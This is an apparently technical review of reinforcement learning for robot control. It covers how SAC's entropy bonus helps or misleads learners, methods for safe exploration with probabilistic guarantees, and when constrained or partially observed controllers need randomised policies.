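Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five seeds for each. They fixed SAC's temperature at 0.2 and gave PPO no entropy bonus. PPO did better on three tasks with complex dynamics:

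- steering a fast vehicle onto a curved path, with control of steering and throttle
- flying a quadrotor along a simple path by setting the speed of each of its four rotors
- walking with a small four-legged robot that has eight joints.

SAC learned quickly in an easier version of the quadrotor task, where the controller set only thrust and pitch. With four independent rotors, SAC always failed, while PPO could succeed.

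To see why, the researchers trained a second critic on the data that SAC collected, leaving entropy out of its targets. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's own critic favoured an action that took it further off. The critic without entropy gave high values only to a small region of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO did. On the quadrotor, SAC applied too little thrust at a crucial moment, and the critic without entropy again favoured an action close to PPO's. This is better evidence about entropy than the learning curves are, because both critics learned from the same data, but it covers only one illustrative state from each task.

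SAC did better than PPO on the other three tasks. In one, a point had to get round a wall to reach a goal. PPO headed straight for the wall, since approaching the goal earned an immediate reward, and its policy narrowed before it had found a way round. SAC's wider policy found the ends of the wall. The other two tasks were balancing a two-link arm, which SAC did more reliably, and controlling a hopper. Entropy also misled SAC's policy on the hopper, but with a good result. At one stage of training, the hopper leaned forward in a way that the plain critic rated as a poor move but that later led to higher rewards.

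### Taking future entropy out of the critic

If entropy caused the failures, removing it in the right states should help. Zhang and colleagues built SAC-AdaEnt, a modified SAC, to test this. It trains both critics throughout and works through each training batch state by state.

1. It draws several actions from the current policy and scores them with both critics.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores, which equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.
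3. It updates the policy with the ordinary SAC critic if the similarity is above a threshold, and with the plain critic if not.

The policy keeps its bonus for immediate randomness in both cases, and only the expected future entropy is removed. The table shows average returns and their standard deviations.

| Task | SAC, temperature 0.2 | SAC, automatic temperature | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
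| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the most convincing. On the vehicle, the improvement is about as large as the spread between runs. The hopper kept most of its average return, but its results became three times as variable. The same modification improved the scores of soft Q-learning, another entropy-based algorithm, by about a quarter on the vehicle and quadrotor, so the problem isn't limited to SAC. Automatic tuning, which changes the temperature for all states at once, improved results on the vehicle but worsened them on the quadrotor.

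Zhang and colleagues don't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. It has to compare the critics across the whole range of actions, which a few samples can't cover when there are many joints. Cosine similarity is also a weak test of whether the critics conflict. In the toy problem, the two first choices score about −0.6 and −0.3 with entropy and about 1 and −1 without it, which gives a similarity of −0.3 and reveals the conflict. If every score were 100 lower, the critics would still rank the two choices in opposite orders, but the similarity would be above 0.999.

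*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) removed future entropy from the critic in every state. In one of its examples, a controller moves along a row of five positions, losing 0.05 points per step, and the run ends when it reaches the far right. Only a tenth of the action range moves it right. At a temperature of 0.2, random actions earn a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so staying in the row scores higher than finishing, and soft actor-critic (SAC) almost never finished. In a walking task, a robot trained with SAC learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, which prolonged the episode and earned more entropy reward.

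Their simplified version matched or beat SAC on most tasks, though the two differed little on standard locomotion. SAC had difficulty meeting an expected-cost limit on two of six navigation tasks, while the simplified version met it on all six. In a test with a new obstacle, the simplified version earned 9.68 points against SAC's 9.46, so it was no less robust there.

Removing future entropy could still have a drawback, since the same term keeps a controller away from a cliff. Yu and colleagues measured returns with a new obstacle and with altered rewards, but didn't test whether controllers stayed out of a failure set when noise disturbed their actions.

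### Why the same bonus can protect and mislead

The entropy bonus favours roomy states whether they are safe or doomed. The penalty for failure has to separate the two, and how large it must be depends on the temperature. In the toy problem, the learner prefers the good state when

1 + (points lost in the bad state) > α ln 10,

since the bad state offers ten times as much room. (The formula ignores the tiny contribution of actions that lose 20 points, which matters only at high temperatures.) At α = 1, the preference reverses once the bad state costs more than about 1.3 points. If it still costs 1 point, the preference reverses when the temperature falls below about 0.87.

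The table uses the exact formula. The last column shows what happens if the controller always takes its most probable first action.

| Temperature | Points lost in the bad state | Sampled runs that enter the bad state | State chosen by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57% | bad |
| 1 | 1.5 | 45% | good |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5% | good |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05% | good |
| 5 | 5 | 72% | bad |

Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the mode safe for a given problem and temperature. Zhang and colleagues choose the temperature first and then construct a problem that misleads the learner. Both theorems can be true because the first doesn't guarantee that a small penalty is enough. At a temperature of 1, for example, the toy problem misleads the learner if the bad ending is worth anything between −1.3 and 1 point.

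A failure penalty also helps only if the designer has marked the bad outcome as a failure. The pendulum and hopper in the protective experiments had large penalties for failure. The vehicle and quadrotor lost points for distance from the target and for leaving the path or tilting, but their rewards had no separate penalty for an unrecoverable error. The hopper on which SAC benefited from a risky lean had no such penalty either.

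The learner's preference also depends on what happens after the error. In the toy problem, the controller takes one more random action in the bad state, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to that state's value. If the run ended on entry with the same loss of 1 point, the bad state would be worth −1 and the learner would prefer the good state, which is worth −0.61. Ending runs at failure, as in the pendulum and hopper tests, doesn't always prevent the problem. If the loss on entry were only half a point, the learner would still prefer the bad state.

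Another part of the disagreement comes from testing a policy's mode instead of sampling from it. At a temperature of 1 and a loss of 1.5 points, the mode always reaches the good state, but 45% of sampled runs do not. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same policy if one tested the mode and the other sampled. At a loss of 1 point, the mode does worse than sampling because it enters the bad state every time.

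The bad state may be the sensible choice for a machine with imprecise actuators. If disturbances push the second action out of the narrow band with probability p, the good state is worth 1 − 21p on average, which is less than the bad state is worth when p exceeds about 9.5%. A controller that accepts a small certain loss to avoid a state where most actions are disastrous behaves as the protective view predicts. Whether this choice is a mistake depends on how precisely the controller can act after training.

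### What a comparison of SAC with PPO leaves open

SAC and PPO differ in much more than their use of entropy. For example, SAC reuses old data. In the vehicle experiment, the two also had different network activations and batch sizes, and the learning rate for SAC's policy was about three times PPO's.

The vehicle's reward also suggests that a fully converged learner should control it precisely. At a temperature of 0.2, a policy that keeps both controls within a tenth of their ranges loses about 0.2 × 2 × ln 10, or 0.92 points of entropy bonus per step, compared with one that uses the full ranges. The path has a radius of 10 units, and the stated penalty for being one unit outside it is 6.3 points per step. The theorem may explain why SAC steered loosely, but errors in its critics or a policy that settled too early could have contributed to the larger failures.

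Later work shows that SAC's performance depends heavily on implementation. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained seven different legged robots on rough terrain, using reward functions designed for PPO. SAC had previously done worse than PPO in this kind of large-scale simulation. The team based the action limits on the robots' joints, started with less noise, stopped treating time limits as failures, and let rewards spread back over several steps at once. With these changes, SAC matched PPO on the four-legged robots and surpassed it on humanoids, while keeping its entropy bonus. Its results still varied more between seeds, and Sabatini and colleagues consider it an open question when entropy helps.

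*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) compares tuned versions of SAC and TD3 for training humanoids. This is a closer comparison than SAC against PPO, because TD3 also reuses old data but has no entropy bonus. SAC did slightly better on several walking tasks and on a long dance. The researchers suspect that entropy improved exploration, but they didn't test this separately. They had to cap the policy's spread and start the temperature at 0.001, because high initial values sometimes made learning unstable.

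PPO can also settle on useless behaviour without an entropy bonus. In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), which simulated a two-armed space robot, SAC reached 80% success with all five seeds and PPO never did. PPO learned to keep collecting reward without completing the task. SAC's motions were also more accurate, so a task's need for precision isn't enough to predict that SAC will do worse than PPO.

### An experiment that would settle it

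The useful comparison would vary both the temperature and the failure penalty while keeping the algorithm and tasks the same. Massiani and colleagues did this only on their small grid. The nearest equivalent on robots is *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which varied the entropy target within one SAC-based algorithm. The target made little difference to final performance on two robot hands and on a humanoid on two kinds of terrain. But the algorithm adjusted the temperature automatically, and the study didn't vary a failure penalty or count failures under disturbance.

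A better test would be to train SAC on the pendulum, hopper, vehicle and quadrotor at five fixed temperatures and five penalties, including zero. Researchers would repeat every setting with future entropy removed from the critic, keeping the networks, data and learning rates constant. They would then run both the mode and the sampled policy, with and without action noise, and record failures separately from task completion. They should also repeat some settings with runs that continue after failure, to measure the effect of entropy collected after that point.

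If entropy also protects controllers on precise tasks, the vehicle's mode should fail less often under noise as the temperature rises, provided the penalty is large enough. That advantage should shrink when future entropy is removed. If failures instead rise with temperature even at the largest penalties, and removing future entropy eliminates them, Zhang and colleagues' explanation would apply well beyond cases of badly chosen rewards.

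With 25 seeds per setting, the main comparison would need 5,000 training runs. Massiani and colleagues' 500 runs on the pendulum and hopper took about 450 hours on graphics processors, so the full test might take about 4,500 hours if runs on the new tasks are similar in length.

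## How a feasible region can be found without leaving it

A designer can confine a controller to permitted actions only if they know which actions those are, and they often have to learn this through exploration. The braking car's stopping distance depends on its maximum braking, which the designer may not know on a wet road. From 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop at 5 m/s² but 100 m at 2 m/s². The designer can measure the maximum by having the car brake hard, but if it does this at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle, it may hit the obstacle.

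A careful driver would run the first test at 5 m/s and far from the obstacle, where even the weaker brakes stop the car in about 6 m. Each result would show what is safe at a slightly higher speed. This works only if the first test is safe and there is some reason to think that results at one speed apply at the next. Methods for safe exploration get this initial knowledge from a policy already known to be safe, a model that includes uncertainty estimates, or a learned estimate of future safety violations. The learned estimate is the weakest basis because training it usually requires some failures.

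### What "safe during training" can mean

Suppose a robot learns over 1,000 runs. The strictest requirement is that no run enters the failure set. A method that learns the feasible region from noisy measurements generally can't guarantee this, because noise can make an unsafe state look safe. It can instead limit the probability of failure, either over the whole of training or on each run. A 1% limit over the whole of training means at least a 99% chance of no accidents, while a 1% limit on each run allows about ten accidents.

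*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a limit of the first kind. With probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the algorithm tries in T iterations satisfies the constraints. To keep the total risk of breaking a constraint at 1% over 1,000 iterations, δ has to be 0.00001.

Some guarantees of "zero violations" cover only average cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy's violation as the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit. With high probability, the total violation is bounded during a first estimation phase and zero afterwards. A policy with zero violation in this sense can still crash in some runs. Other methods have no guarantee, only experiments in which they failed less often than the methods they were compared with.

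### Expanding outwards from known safe states

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a method for tuning a machine's settings safely. It models the unknown performance with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every untested setting x. SafeOpt tries only settings where μ(x) − βσ(x) is above a safety threshold. If the prediction is 3, the standard deviation 0.5 and the threshold 1.5, it accepts the setting with β = 2, which gives a value of 2, but not with β = 4, which gives 1.

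The guarantee depends on a large enough β. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proven value with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. Calculating the proven value requires an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is. Engineers currently have no reliable way to derive such a bound from what they know about a machine. In simulations, both problems led to safety violations.

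*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that estimates the norm from data and is designed to overestimate it. But the proof still depends on an assumption about the unknown function's norm, namely that it follows the same distribution as the norms of functions that the program generates at random. Fiedler and colleagues rely instead on bounded noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change. Engineers can sometimes get this constant from physics or a detailed simulation.

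A moving robot has a further problem. SafeOpt can try any setting it has certified, whereas a robot has to travel to a new state and may be unable to return. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, address this for a planetary rover on a map of grid cells. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, repeats four steps:

1. The rover measures a safety score in the cells it visits, and the program computes a lower bound on the true score in each.
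2. The program certifies nearby cells. If a cell's score is at least 0.6, the threshold is zero and the score changes by at most 0.2 per metre, every cell within 3 m is safe.
3. It keeps only the certified cells that the rover can reach and then leave again through other certified cells. A flat crater floor may be safe to stand on and still trap the rover.
4. It sends the rover to the edge of the certified region, choosing the cell with the least certain safety score.

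With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell during the run. On real Martian terrain data, it had no safety violations and found nearly three times as many safe cells as a Gaussian-process method. The rover chooses where to go next based on uncertainty, not at random.

The method requires a safe starting cell, exact knowledge of where each move will take the rover, and a correct Lipschitz constant. If the score in the example can actually change by 0.3 per metre, a cell certified from 3 m away may score −0.3.

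### A cautious policy as a fallback

Most robots' movements can't be predicted exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model with stated uncertainty, draws a finite set of possible dynamics from it, and requires the policy to be safe under all of them. This approximates a worst case that is too hard to compute. For the car, the samples might have maximum braking of 4.2, 4.6 and 5 m/s², so the policy would have to leave 47.6 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the true value were 4 m/s², outside the sampled range, the car would need 50 m. Under regularity conditions, the method keeps the system safe throughout learning with high probability. The team also tested it on robot hardware.

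Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine an uncertain model with a policy that performs poorly but is safe. This policy, the prior, comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a bolder policy act for as long as

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < budget.

The estimate assumes that the controller takes the proposed action and follows the prior from then on. Suppose the budget is 10, the run has already cost 4, and there is no discounting. The controller carries out the proposed action if its estimate is 5, but if the estimate is 7, the prior chooses the action instead.

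To make the estimate pessimistic, the program adds a penalty wherever its model is uncertain. The penalty for unfamiliar manoeuvres is therefore high at first and falls as data accumulate. The bolder policy trains inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. A simulated run ends wherever the prior would take over, and the bolder policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have obtained. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. It therefore learns to avoid handing over to the prior when it can safely obtain more reward by itself.

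With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This is stronger than a guarantee for the finished policy alone, but it still limits only the average cost. The proof also requires a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, the same kind of bound that Fiedler and colleagues say engineers can't supply. The prior must also keep costs low from every state, including those that only the bolder policy would reach. In practice, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty, so the guarantee depends on how well that disagreement reflects the real error.

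On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior with incorrect dynamics and then continued learning with the correct ones. SOOPER kept average cost within the limit throughout training on all five. They also used it to train a real remote-controlled race car, at 60 decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up with about twice the prior's reward, and average cost again stayed within the limit. They leave high-probability limits on particular states for future work.

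### How far a new policy can move from a safe one

A safe policy can also support a guarantee without any model. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit how much more likely a new policy can make any action than a safe base policy does. If

π_new(a|s) ≤ α π_base(a|s) for every action a and state s,

then

probability of failure under the new policy ≤ ε_base αᵀ,

where ε_base is an upper limit on the base policy's failure probability and T is the maximum number of steps in a run.

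The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The environment is the same under both policies, and each action is at most α times as likely under the new policy. Any run that ends in failure is therefore at most αᵀ times as likely, and so is failure overall.

In their experiment, about 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper limit of 0.9% on its failure probability, and T was 21. With α = 1.12, the bound for the new policy is about 10%, and with α = 1.25 it is about 98%. The table shows the largest α that keeps the bound at 10% if the base policy's limit stays at 0.9%. The last column applies this α to an action that the base policy takes 20% of the time.

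| Steps per run | Largest α | Highest new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.27 | 25.4% |
| 21 | 1.12 | 22.4% |
| 100 | 1.024 | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0024 | 20.05% |

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes, and by then the new policy can hardly differ from the old one. Cloete and colleagues kept their runs short by making decisions a tenth as often as usual. They also cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21 once the base policy had learned to finish in about 14.

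The base policy must be random, because the new policy can never take an action to which the base policy gives zero probability. When both policies are Gaussian, the new one can shift its mean only if it has a smaller spread. Otherwise the ratio of its probability density to the base policy's grows without limit in one tail. If the car's base policy has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and α = 1.12, the new policy can change the average braking by only about 0.055 m/s². Switching off a Gaussian policy's randomness makes the ratio infinite, so the guarantee no longer holds, even if the controller always takes the safe policy's average action.

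Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot, counting a run as a failure if the robot touched a hazard or did not reach its goal in time. They ran each version 1,000 times and computed an upper limit on its failure probability. That limit stayed near 2.5% as α rose from 1 to 1.25, while the theoretical bound rose from 0.9% to about 100%, so the theory was far too pessimistic for this task. At α = 1.12, where the bound was still useful, successful runs became only 2% shorter. A policy trained with α = 100 shortened them by 14% and its upper limit was still about 2.5%, but the theory gives no guarantee at that value of α.

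The bound applies to each run separately, so a 10% bound would allow about 100 failures in 1,000 training runs. It also does not cover the process by which the base policy learned to be safe. Cloete and colleagues trained their base policy in simulation with SAC, which does not protect against failures during training.

### The safety paradox

A learner with no safe policy and no model has to estimate danger from its own failures, which become rarer as it improves. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue that having fewer violations to learn from can make the learner estimate the feasible region less accurately, so that the policy relies on a wrong boundary and becomes less safe again. They call this the safety paradox. Rare rewards don't cause this problem, because a learner that gets better at finding them also gets more examples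 to learn from.

Their estimate of danger is

F(s) = E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is zero if the policy never violates the constraint. With γ = 0.97, a state ten steps from a certain violation scores 0.74, and one 100 steps away scores 0.05. The program learns F from random batches of 256 stored steps. If 5% of the stored steps are violations, a batch contains about 13 of them. If only 0.1% are, about three quarters of the batches contain none.

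Yang and colleagues support the argument with a bound on the relative error of estimating F by averaging the results of several runs of the policy. One part of the bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the number of steps to a violation, and shrinks with more runs. The other part is proportional to the variance and grows exponentially with the average number of steps. With the variance unchanged, raising that average from 20 to 100 steps makes this part about 11 times as large. A second theorem gives conditions under which the variance also grows as the policy becomes safer.

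These theorems are only modest evidence for the paradox. A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error, and part of this bound stays constant as the program averages more runs, although the true error shrinks. The second theorem also requires each step to have at least a 50% chance of bringing the system closer to a violation. It describes a policy that is certain to fail but takes longer to do so, which is very different from a policy that is almost safe.

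The proposed remedy is to train a second policy, the dual policy, that tries to violate the constraint:

1. The main policy collects data until more than 95% of recent states look feasible.
2. The dual policy then collects half of the new data. A limit on how far the two policies may differ keeps its violations close to situations that the main policy encounters.
3. The program reweights the dual policy's data by the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities, multiplied along each run, so that the estimates still describe the main policy.

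The same kind of products make SPoRt's bound grow extremely large over long runs. Here they can shrink the weights to zero, which is another reason to keep the policies close together.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks with five seeds each. It had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms compared, and its average return was close to the highest. On a task where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, the dual policy reduced the average number of violating steps per run from 0.61 to 0.09 late in training. On a pushing task it fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but this difference was smaller than the spread between seeds. With the dual policy, the stored data contained about ten times as many violations on most tasks, and the estimates of F were more accurate on all four tasks where the team checked them. This comparison supports the paradox better than the theorems do,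 because the versions with and without the dual policy differed only in how they collected and used the extra violations.

The boundary is still approximate. Estimation errors keep F slightly above zero almost everywhere, so the program treats a state as feasible if F is at most 0.1. With γ = 0.97, this threshold also admits states from which a violation is certain but at least 76 steps away.

The dual policy needs constraint violations during training because it finds the edge of the feasible region by deliberately crossing it. Yang and colleagues designed it for simulators and require only the final policy to be safe. The quality of the simulator therefore limits the quality of the result. They say that learning on a real machine would need additional safe-exploration methods, typically with a model in which violations do no harm.

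### Learning more from few failures

Other methods try to learn more from the failures already in the data. A safety critic, a network that estimates future cost, tends to underestimate danger when unsafe events are rare. Conservative critics correct this by raising the estimates, but if they raise them almost everywhere, the critic no longer shows which direction is safer. The Uncertain Safety Critic from *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) raises the estimates mainly where it is uncertain, and doubles the adjustment where the predicted cost is above average. It also fills gaps in the data with artificial targets based on similar, better-understood actions.

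On one navigation task, this reduced the error in the critic's slopes by 83% compared with an ordinary safety critic. The effect on safety was smaller. The paper's headline figure is a cut of about 40% in violations compared with an algorithm that had no safety constraint. It comes from a button-pressing task, where average cost fell from 9.50 to 6.01. On the same task, an ordinary safety critic reached 5.96 and a conservative one 5.57, though both earned less reward. All four methods exceeded the limit of 5. The new method stayed within its limit on only two of the six tasks, and it has no guarantee.

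*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how the policy learns. At each update, the method looks for a nearby policy that performs worse, works out how to improve it, and applies that change to the current policy. This gives rare bad actions more influence. Suppose a Gaussian policy with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 draws an action of 3. With the paper's example setting, that draw changes the policy about 30% more than usual if the action turned out badly, and about 24% less if it turned out well. The method judges outcomes by reward and cost combined, so it treats a rare action that was merely unproductive the same way as a dangerous one.

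Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several established algorithms and tested it on two navigation tasks and two walking robots, with five seeds each. It improved safety, performance or both in every comparison. It also reduced the walking robots' total number of falls during training, which is the right measure for a machine that has to learn in the real world. Runs with very high costs became rarer too. But the two-legged walker still fell in at least about one run in twenty, and the method has no safety guarantee. The comparison also somewhat favours SHAPO, because the team tuned its additional settings but left the original algorithms' settings fixed.

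### Exploring widely within an average limit

A designer may want a controller to explore as much of its environment as a safety limit allows. High action entropy doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the jittering robot showed. Nor is it necessary, since a robot mower that follows fixed rows has zero action entropy and covers the whole lawn. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, therefore maximise the entropy of the state-action pairs that the controller visits:

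H(λ) = −Σ λ(s,a) ln λ(s,a),

where λ(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the controller spends taking action a in state s. They subtract a penalty of β times the square of any excess over the limit. With β = 10, an excess of 0.01 costs only 0.001, so the best policy under this objective can end up slightly over the limit. A larger β reduces the excess but slows learning.

With finitely many states and enough training, the last policy comes within ε of the best possible entropy, and its expected excess over the limit is at most ε. The number of runs needed grows as ε⁻⁶, so halving ε requires 64 times as many runs. Unlike SOOPER's guarantee, this one doesn't cover the policies the program runs during training.

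In one test, a cart had to swing a pole upright without moving too far along its track. Over the last 500 rounds of training, 94% of the policies from Wolf and colleagues' method exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 53% for a primal-dual method whose policies kept alternating between meeting and exceeding it. On a grid world, the figures were 92% and 51%. An engineer who stops training late is therefore much more likely to get a policy that meets the limit on average with Wolf and colleagues' method.

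## What is lost when a controller stops acting at random

A limit on average cost can mean that the best finished controller acts partly at random. Removing the randomness then lowers the return or breaks the limit. Randomness can also help when the controller can't observe everything that matters, or when an opponent learns to predict its actions. A small amount of memory can often replace randomness, though not against an opponent.

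### When the limit is on average cost

Suppose a machine chooses between two actions at the start of each run. The safe action earns 1 point at a cost of 0, the fast one earns 3 points at a cost of 1, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. A deterministic controller has to choose the safe action every time, so it earns 1 point per run. A controller that chooses the fast action with probability p earns 1 + 2p points on average, at an average cost of p. With p = 0.5, it earns 2 points on average and just meets the limit, but half of its runs have a cost of 1.

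Removing the randomness from such a mixture can reduce what it earns or break the cost limit. If the limit were 0.4, the best mixture would choose the fast action in 40% of runs and earn 1.8, but a controller that always took its most likely action would choose the safe one and earn only 1. If the limit were 0.6, the most likely action would be the fast one, and always taking it would raise the average cost from 0.6 to 1. Removing the noise usually lowered costs in Montenegro and colleagues' experiments, but there the noise was spread around a single rule.

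Ordinary decision problems have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, so only the limit creates a need to randomise. Altman's 1999 theory of constrained decision processes, as restated in *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), implies that a random rule based on the current state alone can do as well as any rule that uses the whole history. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a controller with K limits on long-run average cost never needs to randomise in more than K states.

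A controller with K cost limits can perform optimally while randomising in at most K states. Let x(s,a) be the share of time the controller spends in state s taking action a. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so a linear program can find the best ones. At least one optimal solution has no more non-zero shares than the program has independent constraints, which number at most one per state plus one per cost limit. Every state the controller keeps visiting uses at least one non-zero share, which leaves at most K for additional actions. With 10,000 states and one limit, the controller needs to randomise in at most one state, whereas an entropy bonus makes it randomise in all of them.

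The even mixture, like the policies that ProSh's shield allows, may be acceptable when the cost is brake wear, but it isn't safe when the cost is a collision. A stricter limit reduces the crashes, but the best mixture still gains reward by allowing some. At a limit of 0.01, it earns 1.02, which is 2% more reward in exchange for one crash in a hundred runs.

Randomising has no advantage when the limit must hold in every situation the controller can reach. Once the machine has taken the fast action, it has used twice its allowance of 0.5, so such a limit forbids that action. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a deterministic policy is then sufficient. Wherever a policy randomises, each of its options must meet the limit on its own, so the controller can take the one with the highest reward. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR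 for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds a similar contrast for conditional value at risk, the average of the outcomes in one tail of a distribution. A controller may need to randomise to maximise this value, because varied behaviour suits risk-seeking, but not to minimise it.

Even for brake wear, the machine doesn't need to choose at random. It can alternate between the fast and the safe action, which earns the same 2 points per run with the same average wear. For problems with a single limit, the work on past-dependent policies proves that a fixed rotation of this kind is optimal in the long run. Alternating also makes total wear more predictable. In 100 runs it uses the fast action exactly 50 times, whereas a fair coin would choose it 60 times or more in about 3% of such batches. If the fast action causes a collision instead of wear, alternating makes every second run end in one.

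### When different situations look the same

A robot that can't tell two situations apart has to use the same rule in both. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, use a problem with two states to show how badly this can turn out. For example, a cleaning robot might work in two identical rooms. "Go left" takes it to the left room and "go right" takes it to the right one. It earns a point for changing rooms and loses one for driving into the wall of the room it is in.

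If the robot always goes left, it changes rooms at most once and then drives into the same wall forever, losing a point each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is at best 1 − 9 = −8. If it tosses a coin at every step, it gains and loses equally often and averages zero. If it alternates between left and right, it loses at most one point, on its first move, and then earns a point on every move, for a return of at least 8. A robot that could see which room it was in would earn 10.

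Randomness is therefore an easy but poor substitute for memory. It gets the robot out of the loop, but the robot still doesn't know where it is. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives another example, in which a controller can reach its goal optimally with either a little memory or random choices. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the amount of randomness a memoryless controller needs depends on how many states look alike, whatever the reward. The controller needs the most randomness where observations are most ambiguous, and none where they identify the state.

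If hitting the wall destroyed the robot, the coin-tossing version would have a 50% chance of surviving its first move and a 25% chance of surviving two. Random draws help with hidden state only when a wrong guess does little harm. Otherwise, the designer needs better sensors, a record of recent observations, or an action that is safe in every state the robot might be in. For example, a car that can't tell whether it is travelling at 10 or 20 m/s should brake as if it were travelling at 20.

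### When someone is trying to predict the controller

In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman tested predictability in a football game on a four-by-five grid. Two players choose their moves at the same time, and a player who runs into the other loses the ball. A defender who knows which way the attacker will go can stand in the way, so a clever opponent can block any deterministic attack indefinitely.

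He trained two players with ordinary Q-learning, which produces a deterministic policy, and two with a version that allows for the worst opponent. In each state s, the second method looks for the action probabilities that achieve

V(s) = max over π of [min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s,a,o)],

where o is the opponent's move and Q is the value of the resulting pair of moves. He then fixed each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The deterministic players won none of their games against their challengers, while the randomised ones won 35.0% and 37.5%. A perfect player would have won half.

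A weaker test would have hidden the problem. Against an opponent with simple hand-written rules, one of the deterministic players won 76.3% of its games, more than either randomised player, because it happened to have learned a defence that suited that opponent.

Few physical controllers face an opponent like this, though a patrol robot might. Drivers could learn to push in front of an automated car that always gives way, but a car that gave way at random would be more dangerous.

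### Forty agents in eight games

Engineers rarely know in advance whether a trained controller relies on its randomness. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, measured this in eight Atari video games. They used PPO to train 40 agents, five per game, and ran each agent for 100 episodes under each of eleven methods of choosing actions. One method always took the most likely action, five sampled actions at different temperatures from 0.1 to 10, and five dropped the least likely actions or flattened the distribution.

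The table gives average scores for four of them. The number in brackets is the standard deviation divided by the average, so a smaller number means steadier play.

| Game | Most likely action | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 (0.44) | 984 (0.41) | 1,106 (0.44) | 1,056 (0.46) |
| Boxing | 98.2 (0.03) | 98.1 (0.02) | 98.0 (0.02) | 96.6 (0.04) |
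| Breakout | 154 (0.96) | 198 (0.78) | 242 (0.59) | 205 (0.72) |
| Enduro | 775 (0.24) | 787 (0.25) | 780 (0.26) | 678 (0.26) |
| Freeway | 21.4 (0.07) | 21.4 (0.07) | 21.4 (0.07) | 22.0 (0.08) |
| KungFuMaster | 22,803 (0.54) | 31,318 (0.34) | 19,290 (0.23) | 13,740 (0.24) |
| Pong | 21.00 (0.00) | 20.99 (0.01) | 20.95 (0.01) | 20.84 (0.03) |
| Qbert | 3,894 (0.18) | 3,778 (0.24) | 3,440 (0.37) | 2,405 (0.68) |

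Deterministic play was best in Boxing, Pong and Qbert, and some randomness was best in the other five games. That count overstates the benefit of randomness, because ten of the eleven methods were random in at least some games and so had more chances to score best by luck, and because the gains in Enduro and Freeway were only 2% and 3%. The convincing cases are Breakout and KungFuMaster, where a little randomness raised average scores by 57% and 37% and made play steadier. The lowest score rose from 6 to 22 in Breakout and from 3,400 to 7,000 in KungFuMaster.

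More randomness usually made performance worse. The Pong agents won every deterministic game 21–0, but at a temperature of 2 their average score fell to 14.6 and their worst to −19. Their relative spread, which is the spread divided by the average score, rose to 0.38. The paper's headline figure of 2.90 for Pong comes from a method that drops the two least likely actions and divides the probability among the rest by a linear formula instead of a softmax. That figure is inflated because the method's average score was only 2.8, and dividing by a number so close to zero produces a large ratio.

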